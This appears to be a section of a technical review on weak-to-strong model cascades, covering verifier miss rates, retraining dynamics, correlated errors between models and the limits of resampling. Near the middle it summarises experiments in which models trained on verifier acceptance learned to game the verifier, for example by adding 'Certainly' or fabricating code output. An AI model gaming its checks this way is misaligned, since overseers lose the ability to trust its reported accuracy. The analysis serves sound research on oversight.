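*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Inter-Cascade, a system that leaves the weak model's parameters unchanged. The strong model answers each deferred query and also writes a short strategy for solving problems of that kind. The system stores the strategies and adds the most relevant ones to the weak model's prompt when similar queries arrive.

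Under their Theorem 2.2, the upper bound on the error rate above a confidence threshold falls whenever the number of answers above the threshold stays the same or grows while the number of errors among them shrinks. The theorem also gives an approximation for the size of the fall. At the support desk, a threshold of 0.85 failed calibration because 25 of the 300 answers above it were wrong, which gave an upper bound of 10.8%. Suppose that with strategies in the prompt, 360 answers score above 0.85 and 20 of them are wrong. The bound would fall to about 7.4%, and the same threshold would pass.

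But the theorem assumes that the errors shrink, which is the part an operator would most want proved. The published results allow a check, since the errors are the answers that the weak model kept and got wrong. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, these errors fell from about 30% of all queries to 28%, while the weak model kept far more queries. On questions about the history of NASA, they rose from about 18% to 19%. Across the four main benchmarks, the errors fell on two, stayed level on one and rose on one. A stored strategy can also be wrong, because the system accepts any strategy that the strong model is confident enough about. If the strategy for sale goods gives the wrong return period, the weak model may repeat it with high confidence.

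### A model with two kinds of error

Rajput and colleagues model a verify-all cascade without assuming that all errors shrink. They divide the weak model's errors into those the verifier rejects (detectable error, *d*) and those it accepts (accepted error, *b*). At the support desk, *d* is 18% of queries and *b* is 12%. Corrective retraining has examples only of the errors the verifier rejects.

Three numbers describe a round of training. (The letters *c*, *d* and *α* had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

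- The correction rate *c* is the share of detectable errors that the training removes.
- The spillover *γ* is the number of accepted errors that disappear for each detectable error removed, because the weak model has become better in general.
- The reinforcement *α* is the proportional growth in accepted errors when the training set contains them as correct answers. It is zero under corrective retraining.

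A round removes *cd* detectable errors, so the new values are:

new *d* = (1 − *c*)*d*

new *b* = *b* − *γcd* + *αb*

Suppose *c* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, with *α* = 0.1 under self-training. The table shows results for both kinds of training, starting from the support desk's figures.

| Round | Detectable error | Accepted error, corrective | Miss rate, corrective | Accepted error, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
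| 0 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 0.40 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.51 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 0.64 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 0.76 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 6.9% | 0.86 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 0.92 | 12.2% |

Corrective retraining eventually removes all 18 percentage points of detectable error. Spillover also removes 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points of accepted error, which therefore falls from 12% towards a limit of 6.6%. A higher correction rate would speed up this fall but would not change the limit. Without spillover, accepted error would stay at 12%.

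The miss rate climbs towards 1 although the verifier never changes. Training removes the errors that the verifier can catch, so it misses a growing share of those that remain. An operator who measured the miss rate after five rounds might conclude that the verifier had deteriorated and replace it, even though delivered error had fallen.

Under self-training, the accepted error falls as long as spillover removes more of it than reinforcement adds (*γcd* > *αb*). In the first round, spillover removes 2.7 points and reinforcement adds 1.2. By the third round, so few detectable errors remain that spillover removes only 0.7 points while reinforcement adds 1.0, and the accepted error starts to rise. It passes its starting level in round five. The equations can't describe the long run, because they predict an accepted error above 100% by round 28. Rajput and colleagues point out that if reinforcement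 weakened as it spread, the error would level off at some higher rate.

The value of *α* is a guess, though there is evidence that it is above zero. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports experiments that trained a code-writing model on its own programs after a verifier had filtered them. All the training sets had 944 examples, so they differed only in the kind of mistake the verifier made. When a quarter of the examples were wrong programs that the verifier had accepted, the success rate on new problems was 1.58 percentage points lower than with a clean set. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference. These results support the theoretical model's focus on wrong acceptances. But the drop is in overall success, so it doesn't measure how often the code-writing model repeated the errors it had trained on.

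### A simulation in which retraining works

Rajput and colleagues could not test these predictions on language models, because retraining made their weak models worse. They ran a simulation instead. The task is to sort random inputs into ten classes defined by a fixed random neural network. The weak model is a simple statistical classifier that starts with 140 labelled examples and receives 600 queries in each of eight rounds. The verifier is a stronger classifier that accepts every answer in a blind region covering 70% of the inputs. Elsewhere it accepts only answers that match its own. The corrector always gives the right answer. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

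| Variant | Weak model's error after eight rounds | Delivered error | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.438 | 0.334 | 0.048 |
| Self-training | 0.356 | 0.296 | 0.045 |
| Corrective retraining | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Perfect verifier, training on all queries | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |

Delivered error fell under both kinds of retraining, and fell more under corrective retraining. The apparent error stayed near 4.6% throughout because it mostly reflects the verifier's own mistakes on the 30% of inputs it checks, and retraining the weak model hardly affects those mistakes. As at the support desk, the apparent error counts only rejected replacements from the corrector. In the simulation those are all correct, so the apparent error includes none of the wrong answers that make up the delivered error of 24.9%.

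Several other results follow from the set-up. With a perfect verifier and a perfect corrector, delivered error would be zero even without training. With an imperfect verifier, no query from the blind region ever enters the corrective training set so, as expected, some error remains there, and more remains when the region is larger. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up nearly guarantees these last two findings.

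The simulation did not set the size of the spillover in advance. Accepted error fell by 0.085 when only 0.103 of detectable error could be removed, which implies a *γ* of about 0.83, far above the 0.3 in the support-desk example. The weak model had started with very little data, so almost any new examples would have improved it everywhere. A language model that already does well on most topics may gain much less on topics its training set leaves out.

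Under self-training, the equations allow the accepted error to dip and then rise above its starting level, but in the simulation it was still below that level after eight rounds. The only firm finding about self-training is that it did worse than corrective retraining with the same verifier. Another comparison examines the blind region's effect on the weak model itself. With a perfect verifier and training on wrong answers only, the weak model's error ended at 0.283 instead of 0.304. Part of that small difference comes from having more training examples, not from having examples from the blind region.

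### Adding verifiers or random audits

Rajput and colleagues also simulated two remedies. The first uses several verifiers with independent blind regions and rejects an answer if any of them rejects it. Using four verifiers lowered the initial miss rate from 0.76 to 0.40 and the final delivered error from 0.25 to 0.14, but required four times as much verification.

This depends on the verifiers missing different errors. At the support desk, four independent verifiers that each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 2.6%, but if they all missed the same errors, they would still miss 40%. Rejecting on any objection also increases false rejections, which add no errors in a simulation with a perfect corrector. If each verifier independently rejects 10% of correct answers, the four together reject 34%. The shop would then send 53% of its queries to the corrector instead of 25%. Before any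 retraining, delivered error would fall from 13.25% to 3.4%, but the shop would lose much of the saving.

The second remedy is a random audit, which checks a random share of the queries against a source of correct labels and adds the results to the training set. Auditing 40% of the queries lowered delivered error only from 0.25 to 0.22. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to most audits falling on queries where the verifier has no blind spot, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the blind region covers 70% of the inputs and so should receive about 70% of random audits. The weak model's limited capacity probably matters too. Even with training on every query, its error was 0.248, and if errors are spread evenly, that alone leaves an accepted error of about 0.17 in the blind region. Audits can't train away errors that the weak model is too simple to avoid, so the result is weak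 evidence about audits of a more capable model, or about audits meant to measure error.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The two-population model assumes that the blind region and the mix of queries are fixed, and that the corrector's contribution to delivered error tends to zero. Each assumption is easy to relax in the support-desk example.

A fixed region means that a type of error never moves from detectable to accepted. But training can change a wrong answer without making it right. The weak model might stop inventing return periods that no shop offers, which the verifier always caught, and start giving plausible ones that are still wrong. Let *m* be the share of removed detectable errors that turn into accepted errors in this way. Under corrective retraining the accepted error then tends to

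*b* − (*γ* − *m*)*d*

where *b* and *d* are the starting values. If *m* is 0.5 and *γ* is still 0.3, this is 15.6%, so retraining has raised the accepted error from 12% even though detectable errors have vanished. Rajput and colleagues call the fixed region their least realistic assumption, and their measurements on language models, where larger models' errors were harder to catch, suggest that *m* may not be small.

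Gradual changes in the queries do less harm in this model than sudden ones. Suppose that new topics replace a tenth of the existing ones in every round, and that the weak model makes each kind of error on the new topics at its original rate. The accepted error then settles at 7.6% instead of 6.6%, and a detectable error of 3.3% remains. A sudden change could return the system to its starting point or worse.

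The corrector's contribution to delivered error doesn't tend to zero if the verifier keeps rejecting correct answers. With a false-rejection rate of 10%, the corrector still receives about 9% of all queries once the detectable errors are gone. If it gets 5% of those wrong, it adds nearly half a percentage point, and delivered error ends at 7.1%.

The corrector's errors can also enter the weak model. If 5% of the corrected examples have wrong answers, and the verifier is the same model as the corrector and accepts those answers from the weak model, the effect is the same as setting *m* to 0.05. The final accepted error rises from 6.6% to 7.5%.

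### The same model for a confidence gate

Rajput and colleagues don't treat confidence-gated cascades, but their equations apply with little change. The detectable errors become those the weak model makes when it is unsure, and the accepted errors become those it makes when it is confident. If these start at 18% and 12%, the confident error under corrective retraining again tends to 12% − (*γ* − *m*) × 18%, but *m* is now the share of removed unsure errors that become confident errors.

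In a verify-all cascade, a detectable error becomes an accepted one only if the new answer passes the unchanged verifier. Under a confidence gate, the same wrong answer can become accepted if the weak model's confidence rises. Training on a topic tends to raise the model's confidence on that topic, even if it hasn't learned every case correctly. At *m* = 0.1 the confident error falls to 8.4%, and at *m* = 0.5 it rises to 15.6%. In both cases the unsure errors disappear and the deferral rate falls, so the shop can't tell from its costs whether confident error is rising or falling.

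Deferring some queries at random gives the weak model examples of its confident errors, but slowly. If the shop sends 2% of its queries to the large model regardless of confidence, it collects on average 2.4 such examples in a day of 1,000 queries, compared with 180 examples of errors the weak model was unsure about. In the system of Nie and colleagues, the share of queries deferred at random shrinks as the stream goes on, with a decay factor of 0.97 for the smallest classifier in the film-review tests. If the probability of a random deferral starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.97 after every query, the expected number of random deferrals over an endless stream is only about 33.

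The two theories conflict over the weak model's confident disagreements with the large model. If the no-regret theorem applied to the real system, these disagreements would shrink until the cascade's average cost was no higher than that of the best fixed policy. In the two-population model, they can persist or grow because the system has almost no labels for them. The two-population model is closer to how the system actually works on this point, though it does not predict how large *γ* and *m* are.

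### Theories of training on verified output

A larger body of theory concerns models that train on their own output. When they do so repeatedly, they can lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. Self-training in a cascade is a version of this process in which a verifier filters the output, and theorists have asked how good such a filter must be.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a strikingly lenient answer. They study one round of training for a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data. If the verifier keeps a correct label with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*, training succeeds completely as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

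1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

Above that point, the classifier learns the reverse of the true classes. The condition in effect requires that more correct labels than wrong ones pass the filter. At the support desk, *φ* is 0.9 and *ψ* is 0.4, so the limit is 69%, and the weak model's error of 30% is well below it. If the theorem applied, one round of training on the accepted answers would remove every error. The two-population model instead leaves an accepted error of 10.5% after one round of self-training.

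The predictions differ because the two models place the errors differently. In the theorem, wrong labels are scattered among right ones that outnumber them, so with enough data the retrained model learns the right answers. In the two-population model, the accepted errors fall in a region with no corrective signal. Suppose the weak model is wrong on 60% of returns questions and the verifier accepts 90% of its answers about returns, right or wrong. The limit for that topic alone is 50%, so training reinforces the errors even though the shop's overall figures are well within the limit. The verifier's average accuracy is therefore less informative than its accuracy on the topics where the weak model does badly.

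Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model is not always a better filter. Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting which of Llama 2's summaries to train on.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, follow the process over many rounds. Their model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts data points close enough to its own estimate, which may be wrong. Yi and colleagues prove that the retrained model converges to the verifier's estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point.

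For example, suppose the true delivery time to an island is 10 days, the verifier estimates 11, and each round of retraining halves the distance between the weak model's estimate and the verifier's. A weak model that starts at 14 days moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and its error falls from 4 days towards 1. A model that starts at 8 days moves to 9.5, 10.25 and then 10.63. Its error falls from 2 days to 0.25, then grows towards 1 because its estimate passes the true value as it approaches the verifier's. A model that starts at 10.2 days gets worse from the first round.

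Their simulation of 60 rounds with a biased verifier ended at the verifier's estimate, as the theorem predicts. They also retrained an image generator that was first trained on 500 handwritten digits. It improved quickly and then levelled off, but with weaker verifiers it levelled off early or got worse. Their test on news summaries used human-written references to choose the best summaries, so it did not include a biased verifier.

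The prediction here also differs from that of Rajput and colleagues, and an experiment could settle the disagreement. Under the theorem of Yi and colleagues, two weak models of different quality end up with the same error if they train long enough with the same verifier. In the two-population model, the final error depends on the weak model's initial error. If that were 15% instead of 30% and nothing else changed, the final accepted error under corrective retraining would be 3.3% instead of 6.6%. The predictions differ partly because corrective retraining uses the corrector's answers and leaves out the weak model's own, so a fair test would use self-training.

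If a retrained cascade improved at first and then declined, that pattern alone would not show which mechanism caused it. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) derives the same pattern for linear regression without a verifier. Each round of self-training averages out some of the random noise in the original labels but also loses some of the real signal, and eventually the loss of signal outweighs the reduction in noise.

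A short experiment could miss the decline. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on answers that had passed an automatic check. The share of easier problems it could solve within eight attempts rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, and the share of harder problems rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. These shrinking gains are consistent with the two-population model, in which fewer detectable errors remain each round, but two rounds are too few to rule out a later rise in error.

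### Reward overoptimisation

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a related problem that arises when a language model is trained to earn a high score from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. Rajput and colleagues say that the score keeps rising with further training, while the true quality of the answers eventually starts to fall. Under corrective retraining, they instead expect true error to level off above zero. In their model, true quality can start to fall only under self-training, when accepted errors are reused as labels. They add that a cascade also creates a financial incentive to satisfy the verifier, since every rejection avoided saves money.

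*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how different verifier errors affect training that directly rewards acceptance. The researchers trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier with errors they had chosen. Randomly flipping verdicts slowed learning but barely affected final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

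When the verifier consistently accepted certain wrong answers, the damage lasted. When it also accepted answers close to the correct one, the miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about the fiftieth training step. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and improvement stopped. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they learned to write code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. These results contradict the assumption of a fixed blind region more directly than anything in the cascade literature, since the models learned to produce the errors that the verifier accepted. Corrective retraining never rewards acceptance, so it should be less prone to this problem. Self-training imitates accepted answers, so its risk should fall between that of corrective retraining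 and that of training on the verifier's reward.

The experiments also show that average error rates don't always predict the outcome. Rad and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Egashira and colleagues summarise, proved that with random verifier errors, perfect learning is possible whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The support desk's verifier easily meets this condition, since it accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. But Egashira and colleagues found a case in which accepting a lopsided range of answers around the correct one caused collapse, while accepting a symmetric range, with a strictly higher error rate, caused only a plateau. If training rewards acceptance, the shop could therefore measure its verifier's error rates exactly before the first round and still not know which outcome to expect.

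## Tests of fixed model pairs: which errors the verifier misses

The theories of retraining take the miss rate as given. Most measurements of it come from testing pairs of models once, without retraining, on benchmark questions with known answers.

### Hiding the reference answer

Rajput and colleagues use mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. The weak model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The verifier reads the problem and this solution, then accepts or rejects the solution without seeing the reference answer, as it would in a working cascade, where no reference exists. The program then checks the weak model's answers against the references, which gives the miss rate *β*. The verifier's model, prompt and settings stay fixed, so any difference in *β* must come from the solutions it reads.

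The method needs tasks with checkable answers, but many cascades handle tasks without them. Rajput and colleagues did not extend it to open-ended work such as code review. The method also treats the reference answer as correct. If the reference is wrong and the weak model is right, a verifier that correctly accepts the weak model's answer is counted as missing an error.

### Stronger weak models have higher miss rates

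In the first set of tests, gpt-4o-mini checked solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K. The weak models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each answered 300 problems. The miss rate was 0.12 for the smallest model (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) and 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter model (0.44 to 0.66). The results for the three largest models are too close to rank, partly because strong models make few errors; the 32-billion-parameter model made only 67.

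The miss rates and the widths of their intervals imply roughly these counts:

| | 0.5-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 170 | 78 |
| Wrong and rejected | 150 | 35 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 43 |
| Miss rate | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The larger model makes fewer than half as many errors as the small one, but about twice as many get past the verifier. Even if the corrector fixed every error the verifier caught, about 7% of delivered answers would be wrong with the small model and 14% with the large one. On these figures, upgrading the weak model would increase the number of errors that reach the customer, although fewer would go to the corrector.

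Other studies support this finding. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors when a stronger model had written the answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for advanced mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and could not find the stronger models' errors.

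The effect also appears when the verifier is a set of automatic tests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and used a more thorough set of tests to identify the wrong programs. The share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Fluent explanations don't affect test results, so the difference here must come from the programs.

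### More convincing errors, or different problems?

Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler, more convincing errors. But the 14-billion-parameter model also gets different problems wrong. It solves most of the easy ones, so its remaining errors may come from problems that are hard for the verifier too, or that have faulty reference answers. Either would raise *β* even if the large model's errors were no more convincing than those of smaller models.

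The evidence on difficulty favours Rajput and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four equal groups by how often their 15 models solved them. Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on the harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught had no clear trend. Strong models supply more of the errors on hard problems, which should have lowered the catch rate there, so difficulty alone does not seem to make errors harder to catch. Rajput and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. With the 7-billion-parameter model and gpt-4o-mini, the miss rate was 0.42 on hard competition problems, within the range they found for the larger models on GSM8K.

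Faulty references are a more serious problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues built cleaned "platinum" versions of 15 benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked it by hand if any model disagreed with the reference. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K problems, including one that starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty, and corrected the answer to another. These 27 problems are 9% of the total, though their text gives 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) reports only 2%, with 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems.

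A sample of 300 problems would therefore contain between 6 and 27 faulty ones. In the extreme case, the program marked the 14-billion-parameter model wrong on all of them and the verifier accepted every answer. Removing 6 faulty problems would then lower the large model's miss rate from 0.55 to 0.51, and removing 27 would lower it to 0.31. Since 0.31 is still more than twice the small model's 0.12, faulty problems cannot explain the whole rise in *β*. They could explain the rise in the number of accepted errors, because removing 27 would leave the large model with 16, fewer than the small model's 20.

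The program may also have marked some correct answers wrong because it did not recognise their format. The 32-billion-parameter model was marked wrong on 67 of 300 problems (22%), while Vendrow and colleagues report an error rate of about 5% for leading models on GSM8K. A competent verifier would accept correct answers in an unrecognised format, and each would count as a miss.

A third explanation is that verifiers are more lenient towards strong models' answers, right or wrong. Iyengar tested this on 19 reward models. With one fixed score threshold, 16 of them passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had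 scored higher whether they were right or wrong. An operator can correct this with a new threshold, but only if the verifier gives scores rather than just accepting or rejecting answers.

A test could separate these explanations by using only problems that both the small and the large model got wrong, and comparing how often the verifier accepts each model's answers. Problem difficulty and most faulty reference answers would then affect both acceptance rates equally. Comparing how often the verifier accepts each model's correct answers would measure leniency.

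### What a low miss rate costs

Rajput and colleagues also kept the weak model fixed and changed the verifier. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 78 of 200 hard competition problems wrong (39%).

| Verifier | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

The two stronger verifiers are too close to rank. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers (interval 39% to 53%), more than the weak model's true error rate. Rajput and colleagues conclude that gpt-4.1 achieves its low miss rate by rejecting too many answers, which cancels the saving the cascade was meant to provide.

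Of the 92 answers gpt-4.1 rejected, about 74 were wrong and 18 were correct. Even a perfect verifier would have deferred 39% of queries. Most deferrals happen because the weak model fails so often on these problems, and unnecessary rejections account for only a small share. The better verifier also cuts accepted errors from about 33 to 4, or from 16.5% of all queries to 2%.

Whether the cascade still saves money depends on the cost of each verdict. If the weak model costs a tenth as much as the corrector, a cascade that defers 46% of its queries saves money only if a verdict costs less than 44% of a corrector's answer. A verifier that reasons at length before each verdict could cost more than that.

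Using a stronger verifier does not always lower the miss rate this much. Rajput and colleagues attribute gpt-4.1's success to its ability to solve most of the problems itself. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at checking answers, most clearly at medium difficulty. Stronger verifiers added little on easy problems, and on hard ones, ability helped only above a certain level. When the model writing the answers was strong, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

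Several cheap verifiers are not a dependable substitute either. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, another set of competition problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. If each model had independently accepted half of the answers, that share would be about 15%. Replacing one randomly chosen verifier with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A majority vote amplifies the most common verdict, so it helps only where most verifiers reject the wrong answer.

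### Measuring shared errors

Consider a verifier that answers each question itself and accepts the weak model's answer if the two match. It misses an error only when it makes the same one:

*β* = P(verifier wrong, given weak model wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures the second factor, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. With four options and random errors, they would do so one time in three.

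Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares the models' agreement on all questions, *o*, with the agreement *e* expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would give, and 1 is the maximum.

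Suppose a weak model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right and the verifier gets 90 right. Independent models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and on the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.01, so *e* is 0.64. Here are three pairs with these accuracies:

| | Independent | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Same wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 6 |
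| Both right | 63 | 64 | 68 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Miss rate | 3.3% | 10% | 20% |

In pair B, the models agree on 68 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so *o* is 0.74 and CAPA is 0.10/0.36, or 0.28. When both models err, they agree equally often in pairs A and B, but pair B lets twice as many errors through because its models fail on the same questions more often. CAPA reflects this difference, but an operator needs the miss rate.

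When probabilities are available, CAPA uses them in place of single answers. If one model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the question adds 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 to the total agreement instead of 1.

### Which models share errors

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covers 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the second, which covers 349 models and mostly has ten options per question, they did so on 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

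Models share more errors when they have the same developer or the same underlying architecture. In the larger collection, these were associated with 6.6 and 7.6 extra percentage points of agreement, respectively. More accurate models also share more errors, even when their developers differ. In the smaller collection, the fitted equation predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points in that collection. Goel and colleagues also found, using CAPA, that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Choosing a verifier from another company therefore gives some protection, but two strong models may still make the same errors.

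Faulty answer keys could produce part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to agree on the right answer, which the measure counts as a shared error. On most of the benchmarks they examined, Vendrow and colleagues traced more than half of model failures to faulty labels. It is unclear how much this affects Kim and colleagues' data. Their questions come from the MMLU benchmark, and Vendrow and colleagues found only 2 bad questions out of 270 in its high-school mathematics section.

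Almost every model also tends to choose certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this by using the other models in their sample to estimate how likely a model is to choose each option. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than this stricter baseline predicts. To find a sign of overlap that an operator could observe without labelled questions, Tieman and Markou then measured how much smaller two models' answers to open-ended prompts become when a program compresses them together, which indicates common patterns in the text. Pairs with fewer common patterns shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was weak (an average rank correlation of −0.22), and even the most dissimilar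 pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

Shared errors distort verdicts as the formula for *β* implies. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same developer. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had got 41% right in a multiple-choice version of the test. If the smaller model did no better in free text, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, a miss rate of at least 0.51. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to score higher, even after adjustment for accuracy.

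### Cascades of rubric judges

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how shared errors affect a working cascade. They used 5,003 judgments in nine sets, covering material such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, graded all the material, as did three language models from their vendors' cheaper "flash" tiers.

Language models repeated Jev's confident errors in 96.0% of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected rate of 50.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded scales and collected three verdicts on each error. The expected rate already accounts for a shared tendency to grade harshly, because it uses how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's errors, the observed rate was 86.5% and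 the expected rate was 47.9%.

Some of these errors may be disputes about the label, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. Over all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by a smaller margin, 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the set. Repetition was highest where Jev was most confident, and those are the cases where a confidence-gated cascade keeps Jev's answer.

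Shared errors meant that these cascades could gain little. In the best Jev-first cascade for each graded set, Jev was right and the fallback wrong on at most 14 of the kept items. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each cascade with the best single judge for that set, which was sometimes a version of the classifier. The largest gain in any test condition was 2.7 percentage points, with flash-tier models as the fallback and the threshold chosen in hindsight. In the main runs, with thresholds chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best judge on six of nine sets.

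Decider-first cascades gained at most 1.7 points with flash-tier fallbacks, for a different reason. The Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets. On the learners' essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 9.4% of the judgments that the Decider got wrong and 52.8% of those the Decider got right. Deferring a random essay judgment to Gemini is therefore more likely to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

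The reason to use these cascades is that they cost less. On seven of nine sets, a Jev-first cascade matched the best language model at less than half the price.

### Asking the weak model again

To avoid paying for the corrector, an operator could have the weak model retry until the verifier accepts an answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that no number of retries can make up for the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If every query is equally hard, the accuracy of this procedure cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

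At the support desk, the verifier accepts 750 of the first 1,000 answers, of which 120 are wrong. With equally hard queries, unlimited attempts would therefore leave an error rate of 16%, compared with 13.25% when the corrector answers the rejected queries. The result is worse if difficulty varies. Suppose the weak model has an 85% chance of being right on each of 800 easy queries and a 10% chance on each of 200 hard ones, while the verifier's error rates stay the same. The first round gives the same totals:

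| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries | 800 | 140 |
| Hard queries | 200 | 110 |
| Answers accepted | 750 | 165 |
| Wrong among them | 120 (16%) | 48 (29%) |

The first round settles most of the easy queries, so hard queries make up a much larger share of the second. With unlimited attempts, the final error rate is 22%.

Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models compared, even if computation was free. Some weak models could not do as well as one attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. The experiments used human-written tests that reject no correct program, so they do not measure the effect of a verifier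 rejecting correct programs.

They also found that weaker models are more likely to produce false positives. This is compatible with Rajput and colleagues' finding because they measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Rajput and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass. Out of 100 answers, 10 correct and 4.5 wrong ones pass, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, 90 correct and 3 wrong ones pass, so only 3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

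### From different models to one model over time

The Qwen figures look like a forecast of what happens as a weak model improves. In the two-population model of retraining, 115 detectable errors would have disappeared between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, while accepted errors rose by 23. The share of removed errors that became accepted errors (*m*) would then exceed the spillover (*γ*) by 0.2. The gap was the same in the earlier support-desk example, where retraining raised accepted error from 12% to 15.6%.

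But a larger model is a poor stand-in for a retrained one. Its developer trained it separately, and its size lets it solve problems that the small one cannot. A retrained weak model stays the same size and learns from a narrow set of examples in another model's style. It might learn to sound like the corrector without becoming more accurate, which would raise the miss rate while the weak model's error rate stayed the same. Or it might stop setting out its answers properly, which would make its errors easy to catch. We cannot predict which of these will happen by comparing separately trained models.

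For the same reason, the overlap in errors must be measured both before and after training. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the model it checks changes, which in a retrained cascade means after every round of retraining.

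## Experiments that retrain the weak model on the stronger model's output

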